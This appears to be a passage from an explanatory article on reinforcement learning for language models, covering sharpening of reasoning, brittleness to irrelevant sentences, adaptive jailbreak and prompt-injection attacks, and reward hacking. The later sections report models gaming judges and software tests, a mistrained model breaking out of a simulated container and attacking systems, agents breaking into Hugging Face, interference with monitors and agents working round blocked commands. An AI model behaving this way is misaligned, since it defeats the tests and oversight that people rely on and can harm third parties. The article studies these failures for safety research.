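The reward for reasoning added 15 points on AIME but hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. The last stage, which included rewards for helpfulness, added 25 points on AlpacaEval. Part of that gain may reflect how language models rate replies rather than what people prefer, because DeepSeek used a language model to choose the better replies for its helpfulness reward, and AlpacaEval uses one as its judge.

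Newer models soon got much better contest results than R1. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities. The best human team solved 11, and a version of Google's Gemini solved 10.

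Both companies cited reinforcement learning as part of the explanation, but neither said how much it had contributed compared with a better base model or more computing time per problem. Laboratories rarely disclose this, but the effect is easier to isolate in small public experiments that change nothing else. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 77.5% on a standard test, and from 28.5% to 39.6% on harder olympiad problems.

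### Does the reward add ability?

These gains could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more reliably what it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving each model many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, then:

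pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to the model's score when it gets one attempt, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 16% to 45%. But if it gets 256 attempts at each problem and only one has to succeed, its average score falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

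Yue and colleagues compared reward-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

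A model given many attempts may reach a correct answer by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the results in programming, where code has to pass every test.

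The researchers concluded that reward training concentrates abilities the base model already has, an effect now usually called sharpening. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole curve. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a widely used model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards favour no answer on average. The researchers traced the gain instead to clipping, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Here it strengthened the model's habit of writing out its reasoning as computer code, which was correlated with correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

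*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offered a simpler explanation for part of the gains from random rewards. Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 problems after seeing only the beginning, so the problems were probably in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. Chen and colleagues also point to the format of the answers. A checking program may look for an answer only in a certain place, so a model can score higher by learning to put it there. The gains from random rewards are therefore better evidence about Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 than about rewards in general, but they also cast doubt on other results that rely on the same model and test.

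#### The replies of 2026

Several later experiments also found sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose score rose 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. The fall could be as small as one problem, since those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can erase rare correct solutions, which hurts most on hard problems, where extra attempts would have helped.

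Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a small model's internal activity at 13 points during its reward training. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from that activity. The model's answers improved during training, but the errors became no easier to detect. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

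Yet the same model's score at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of about three of the test's 128 problems. This is weak evidence that the model could solve a wider range of problems. The experiment tested one model with a billion parameters on one kind of arithmetic, and its first measurement came after 200 steps of training.

Chen and colleagues argue that training adds ability but then hides it. If a model gets even one of eight answers to a problem right, its chance of solving that problem within 256 attempts is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can hardly raise that chance, but it keeps making the model's solutions more alike. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised accuracy on a single attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

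They also found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of the new successes may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. In a more convincing second experiment, they trained the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, pushing it away from those answers. Its score at 256 attempts then rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

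Standard GRPO can't learn from a problem when every answer in a group is wrong, because no answer has an advantage over the others. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, showed it worked solutions, and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, the average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The method worked, but it does not show that rewards alone add ability, because the new solutions came from the teacher.

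The model's starting point seems to matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when a model had already imitated correct solutions to the same questions. When reward training started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, the model improved at both 1 and 32 attempts. The starting point can't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in their mathematics experiments, and the pretrained model often overtook the reward-trained one only beyond 32 attempts.

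*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews both sides and concludes that the outcome depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. It cites ProRL, a project that trained its model for an unusually long time. What the model could solve kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks but levelled off on others.

For models of moderate size trained with the standard recipe, the evidence favors sharpening. Sharpening is still a large benefit to someone who wants one correct answer, but it differs from what happened in Go, where self-play took programs from random moves to strategies that no human had taught them. The experiments covered models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what happened in the far larger training runs behind the contest results.

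### Does the training carry over to new rules?

Reward training could help a model apply its existing abilities more flexibly even if it adds no new ones. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared reward training with imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets, where the test replaced compass directions with left and right.

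The table shows the accuracy of the text versions under the changed rules. The percentages for the street task count individual steps.

| | Before further training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Streets | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Imitation made the models much worse under the new rules, while reward training made them somewhat better. Imitation trains a model only on the solutions it is given, whereas reward training uses the model's own attempts, including the failed ones. But reward training worked only after some imitation had taught the model the required format, and the reward-trained model's score in the card game was still poor, at 15%.

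*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that its models kept their performance outside mathematics when trained by reward alone but lost some of it when trained by imitation. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites evidence that models rewarded for solving optimisation puzzles can learn superficial rules of thumb, and that the reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions.

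### Sentences that should make no difference

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, such as a piece of trivia, to mathematics problems. Using a method they called CatAttack, they looked for sentences that misled DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model, and then tried those sentences on R1. R1 became about three times as likely to give a wrong answer, although its error rate had been very low. It also wrote much longer answers to some problems, which makes it slower and more expensive to use even when it is correct.

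The same sentences worked on many problems, so an attacker would not need to study each one. This resembles the perturbations that transferred between Atari agents, except that this attack only requires typing a sentence. It counts as brittleness because the trivia might briefly puzzle a person but would hardly change their arithmetic.

Changing the problem itself can do more damage. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) added a clause to school arithmetic problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Many models used the number in the clause anyway. One small model's accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been trained by reward to reason at length, fell by 17.5 points. People sometimes make this mistake too, which is why school tests include such clauses, but a strong mathematician would rarely make it.

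*MATH-Perturb* (2025) made small edits to harder problems so that the usual method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, another reward-trained model, fell by about 16 percentage points. This was partly because the edits made the problems harder, but the models also tended to apply the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted. Like the agents in CoinRun, they skilfully applied what had worked on the original problems to cases where it no longer did.

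R1 is also sensitive to how a question is presented. Guo and colleagues found that putting worked examples before a question consistently made R1's answers worse, though such examples had helped earlier models such as GPT-3. They recommend stating only the problem and the desired format.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Some inputs are designed to make a model break its rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection is a particular problem for agents that can send messages or spend money.

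Developers have proposed many defences, including extra training, filters and warnings in the prompt, and have usually tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automatic search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and people competing for prizes. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

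Filters had also lost much of their value for agents that see images once attackers took the filters into account. These results do not show that ordinary users will often come across such failures, and some of the attacks took far more effort than most people would make.

### Training attacker and defender together

A defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks has the same weakness as a game agent trained against a single opponent. The usual remedy is to alternate between training an attacker against the defender and training the defender on the resulting attacks. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) instead train two language models at the same time, so each keeps adapting to the other.

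In the AdvGame method, an attacker rewords harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. It tries to make a defender comply with the harmful ones and refuse the harmless ones. The defender tries to help with harmless requests and to answer harmful ones with safe, related information, so it would fail on the harmless requests if it refused everything. Another language model picks the better of two attempts, which the researchers consider more reliable than scoring each one.

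The game is designed so that one side's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss. If the attacker earned reward for any bad reply, it could succeed by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, and the defender would learn little about real attacks. The two models also have separate parameters, whereas in the earlier method Self-RedTeam one model played both roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender.

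The researchers tested AdvGame on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They report that the trained defenders resisted attacks, including strong adaptive ones, better than earlier defended models, and that they remained at least as useful as before. Researchers could also use the trained attacker to test other models for weaknesses.

They also prove that the game has a single equilibrium if each model can independently set its probability for every possible text. Real networks can't do this, so training may not reach that equilibrium. A penalty also keeps the attacker's text close to ordinary language, which makes training manageable but limits the attacks the defender trains against. After training, the defender is again a fixed target, and a new attacker can search for its weaknesses with no time limit.

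### How much of this comes from reward training?

Several of these weaknesses appear in models whose training involved little or no reward for reasoning. The misleading clauses in *GSM-Symbolic* affected nearly every model the researchers tried, and o1-preview was less affected than most. CatAttack's sentences misled DeepSeek-V3 before anyone tried them on R1. The weakness may come from the pretraining that the two models share, although V3 had also had some reward training.

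Jailbreaks are harder to attribute to reward training. A model fresh from pretraining has no rule against harmful requests, so it does not need to be jailbroken. Later training, by reward or by imitation, teaches it to refuse, and attackers find requests that this training did not cover. The refusals fail to generalise to those requests, and there is no strong reason to expect imitation alone to generalise better.

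Reward training plausibly contributes to brittleness. As in games, it does little to correct rare failures. Sharpening also leaves the model with fewer ways to reach an answer, which could hurt when the usual way fails, though the experiments on sharpening did not test this. And a model may learn to satisfy the reward model or the automatic check instead of doing the task.

To test directly whether training by reward makes a model more brittle than training by imitation, researchers would train two copies of one base model, one by each method, until they were equally accurate, and then give both the same altered problems. Chu and colleagues' experiments are the closest to this test, and in them the models trained by reward were less brittle.

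## Earning the reward without doing the task (2016 to 2026)

An agent can also fail because its reward is a poor measure of the task. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting high reward without accomplishing what the designers intended. In 2016, it was mostly a curiosity seen in video games. By 2026, language models were cheating on the tests that graded their software, and Anthropic suspected that rewarding its own models for cheating had contributed to break-ins they carried out.

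### The boat that kept circling

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. Progress towards the finish earns nothing directly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score, assuming that a high score would mean racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

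Suppose the agent can either finish the course in 100 seconds, hitting 30 targets worth 1 point each, or circle and hit three targets every 8 seconds. In 100 seconds, circling earns about 37 points and finishing earns 30. A 10-point bonus for finishing would make racing the better choice if the game stopped after 100 seconds. If the agent could circle for 200 seconds, it would earn 75 points and the bonus would be too small.

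The targets are an example of a shaping reward, which pays for steps on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, note that a shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives every state a score, Φ, and pays the agent for the change in that score:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the distance covered along the course in metres and the discount factor γ is 1, the boat earns 1 for every metre forward and loses 1 for every metre back. A full circle therefore earns nothing, which removes the incentive to circle. The designer still needs a correct reward for the final result.

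### The grader as the victim

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected around 60 such cases by 2020. In one, a robot was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, but it turned the red block over instead. In a discussion of *Specification gaming*, one of the authors explained that part of the robot's reward was a fixed amount for grasping the red block with its bottom face above 3 cm. Flipping the block was the easiest way to earn that reward.

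In another case, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Human judgement had replaced a written rule for giving the reward, but it was unreliable from that camera angle.

These failures closely resemble the attacks described earlier, in which an opponent was trained to find moves that a fixed victim handled badly. In reward hacking, the grader is the victim and the agent in training is the attacker. Nobody has to intend the attack, because ordinary training already searches for whatever the grader scores highly. A reward rule or reward model can therefore be brittle in much the same way as a game agent, accurate on the behaviour its designers expected and badly wrong on other behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation is different because the reward is correct but the agent learns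 the wrong goal from it.

### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. The answers with the highest scores will tend to be good, but they will also tend to have lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality X of an answer with score s, when quality and error Z are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0:

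E[X | s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The gap between score and expected quality doubles, but expected quality still rises. With errors like these, more optimisation raises expected quality by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it.

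Rare, large errors are more dangerous. A system that generates more answers is more likely to find one of these errors, even though the grader is no less accurate. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score from the grader. A system that writes 10 answers and submits the highest-scoring one will submit a worthless answer about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will do so about 63% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always.

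Complete protection against reward hacking is probably unachievable. Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, a substitute reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward (summarised in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). A weak agent may still do well with an imperfect reward, because it never finds the policies that the two rewards rank differently.

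### Larger agents and sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) tested whether more capable agents find ways to earn a flawed reward without doing the task. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point.

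In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller neural networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars travel at 30 metres a second while a twentieth is stopped, but all 20 travel at 27 if it merges. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 27 to 28.5, so the agent earns more reward even though the car never completes its journey.

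Checking the reward on ordinary behaviour would often have missed the problem, because in most cases the flawed reward and the true one rose and fell together. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they tried did little better than guessing on at least one task.

However, four of the nine flawed rewards did no such harm. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game. The count of failures also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. Larger insulin agents reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, but someone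 who cared mainly about the patient's health would call it a success.

### A law for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the same effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimised a language model to score well on those smaller models. They then used the gold model to measure the true quality of the replies.

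The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n replies and the reward model picks one. The more replies there are, the further the selected ones move from what the model usually writes. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π/π₀), the same logarithm that appears in the InstructGPT penalty. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. True quality followed this law:

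R = d(α − βd)

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.1 as an example.

| d | Replies to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

Quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and all the improvement is gone at d = 10. The last two rows only illustrate the formula. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 replies, where d is about 3.2, and some of their reward models were poor enough for quality to peak and fall within that range. They had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

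For reinforcement learning with PPO, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d). PPO moved the model much further from its starting point for the same change in quality, so the same d reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

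Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The widely used penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not give better replies at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

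Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Both models could already write fluent text before training, so perhaps the extra size did not give the larger one new ways to cheat. Two sizes are too few to settle the question. The gold model that judged quality was a neural network rather than a person, so the numbers may not carry over to human judgement.

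Aouad and colleagues worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model where the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution, no method can gain more than:

σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2M) ) )

Here σ is the spread in quality and K is the permitted divergence, or d². This version assumes that every comparison is relevant to every prompt. With σ at 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 and a million allow at most 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by less than 40%. Increasing K beyond about log M does not help further and risks over-optimisation. The predicted dependence on data fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well.

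### Judges that approve an empty answer

Some answers are hard to check with a simple program, for example because the same result can be written in many ways. So developers often have a second language model compare the answer with a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a flaw in such judges that the researchers discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained had shortened its answers to fewer than 30 tokens, writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

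They then tested ten meaningless answers on a range of judges. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted three of these answers, as a percentage of questions from several school and university subjects.

| Judge | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | A colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 | 69.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 69.2 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| o1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
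| Claude 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge on a set of 160,000 examples plus 20,000 negative ones. Each negative example was the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled as wrong. The new judge rejected nearly all the meaningless answers, including types it had not been trained on, and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

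*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which a model eventually submitted empty strings for full reward. A hardened judge cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run from 655 to 42. The rest contained coherent but incorrect mathematics, which is harder to spot than an empty string.

A judge can have a serious flaw that training never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a loophole matters only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates and call the result exposure. Their GRPO training used 256 answers per step. At that size, a useless string that appears in 1% of answers, and that the judge accepts 60% of the time, would earn about 1.5 rewards per step. A string that appears in only 0.3% of answers, but that the judge accepts 90% of the time, would earn about 0.7.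 The model should exploit the first string sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

This prediction held in all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to cheat. The string the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. Cheating appeared only on hard problems. Few honest answers earn a reward there, so GRPO gave an accepted fake answer about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy problems.

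The more accurate of two related judges was also easier to exploit, so average accuracy was again a poor guide to the worst case. It graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the other, but the model learned to cheat it in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one.

### Cheating on software tests

The software tests used to reward programming also have loopholes. If a test checks a sorting function on three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass without being able to sort anything. A model with access to the test files can also change the tests or read the expected answers.

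Rogero (2026) collects recent cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a programming test. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another test, and the reviewing model judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. In another study, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification in 72% of the cheating episodes.

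Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Two studies found that they generally do, though in each study one company's models were an exception, and a third found the opposite. These studies tested finished models, so they do not show that reward training caused the cheating. Any model trained on text about programming may look up an answer.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to produce the behaviour from scratch. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each problem had a flawed checker that set the reward and a secure one that revealed cheating. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the method. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for loopholes. Some of the apparent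 cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak test had missed.

The researchers then showed several models examples of 13 kinds of cheating and tested them on 13 other kinds. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Models that are equally able to cheat can therefore differ greatly in how readily they do it.

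Lack of exposure to examples of cheating probably explains much of EleutherAI's failure, because without them the models may hardly ever have tried to cheat. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original model contained any of the 14 cheating patterns, and models trained without added examples of cheating did not learn to cheat within 300 steps. All the main runs that produced cheating began with a model that had seen such examples.

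This is not a general safeguard. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. A stronger model will also try more things, and a large training run gives it many more chances to find a cheat by accident than EleutherAI could provide.

### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

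In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can become less trustworthy in general. They gave a model extra training on artificially written documents about cheating, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims. Rogero adds that later training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

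The spread may depend on how the model learns to cheat. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and did not develop such severe problems. Besides teaching the model how to cheat, the documents added in MacDiarmid's experiment could have taught it to associate cheating with being a bad actor.

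Anthropic ran a larger experiment in 2026, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company deliberately trained a large model, of the same class as its Opus products, on 80 of its own training environments known to be open to cheating. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found flaws in the rest. The company then placed the model in simulated security tests, where another language model made up the results of every action.

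The mistrained model broke out of its simulated container and attacked simulated computers belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. It was willing to alter its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before the extra training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. Some models trained to cheat have also interfered with the systems that monitor them.

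Its behaviour depended strongly on whether a grader was present. In tests with no clear grader and no way to score highly by misbehaving, it appeared well behaved. Anthropic's researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. The effect is therefore narrower than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues reported, but harder to detect, because an ordinary safety test might not include anything that looks like a grader.

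The experiment shows what can happen to one model when cheating is rewarded often. All 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas only some would be in a normal training run. The attacks took place only in simulation. Training an identical model for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments would show how much of the change came from the cheating. Anthropic credits its quality control for the better behaviour of its released models, a conclusion it has an interest in reaching. It also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such problems.

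### The motive at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR published a brief independent investigation and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Rogero, who cites both METR and OpenAI, says the agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. In both accounts, the agents were interested in the grading rather than in Hugging Face.

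How much training contributed is harder to determine. Rogero argues that it was an important cause, because the models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months while their training continued, so successful exploits could have earned reward and become more common. He also cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which the model o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's as training progressed.

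Anthropic's mistrained model supports this explanation. It attacked its surroundings in a simulation based on the incident, and its predecessor did not. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can cause such behaviour, but because it used a different company's model, it does not show that this happened at OpenAI.

Anthropic's separate investigation of its own incidents produced less clear results. It covered four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, the output repeatedly described the environment as a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. The investigators found no single cause in its training. They found this kind of biased reasoning in reinforcement learning runs, but it did not become more common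 as the runs went on. Rewarded cheating could plausibly have contributed to the break-ins, but nobody has measured how much.

### Repairing the environments

The most direct remedy is to remove the loopholes. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on one model after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. In April, the company stopped changing its training environments for about a month and checked them all. It flagged more than 10% for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Some faulty environments had stayed in use because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

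The retrained judges show that repairs can work, but closing one loophole may only lead the model to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that blocked one cheating pattern. The model found another pattern to exploit, and in three of the four runs exposure correctly predicted which one. Developers could use such predictions to decide what to fix next. In a more practical setting, Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain commands that agents had used to find answers online, the agents tried other commands to get round the block.

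### Telling the model not to cheat

Explicit instructions take less work, but they had little effect in METR's 2025 tests. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". When asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the model cheated in 95% of attempts. If there were 20 attempts with each prompt, the difference between 80% and 70% would be just two attempts, so the small changes may be noise, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

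Instructions about what an agent may attack seem to work better, at least for some models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 usually continued in similar replays and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that its target was real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the first instruction still applies, but a model can discover that the second statement is false.

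### Giving permission during training

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in its training prompts that exploiting loopholes is acceptable. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so the reward does not teach it to break rules. The developers leave the permission out when they release the model. The method is meant to keep the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, though it does not stop the cheating in training.

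It was one of three measures that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, along with preventing the cheating and giving the model more varied safety training. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why it works. He also cites a 2026 study in which Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

There is still little independent evidence. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up MacDiarmid's work with openly available code and models. According to a reply in the discussion of their results, bad behaviour was too rare, and the uncertainty too large, to say much about whether inoculation prompting had helped.
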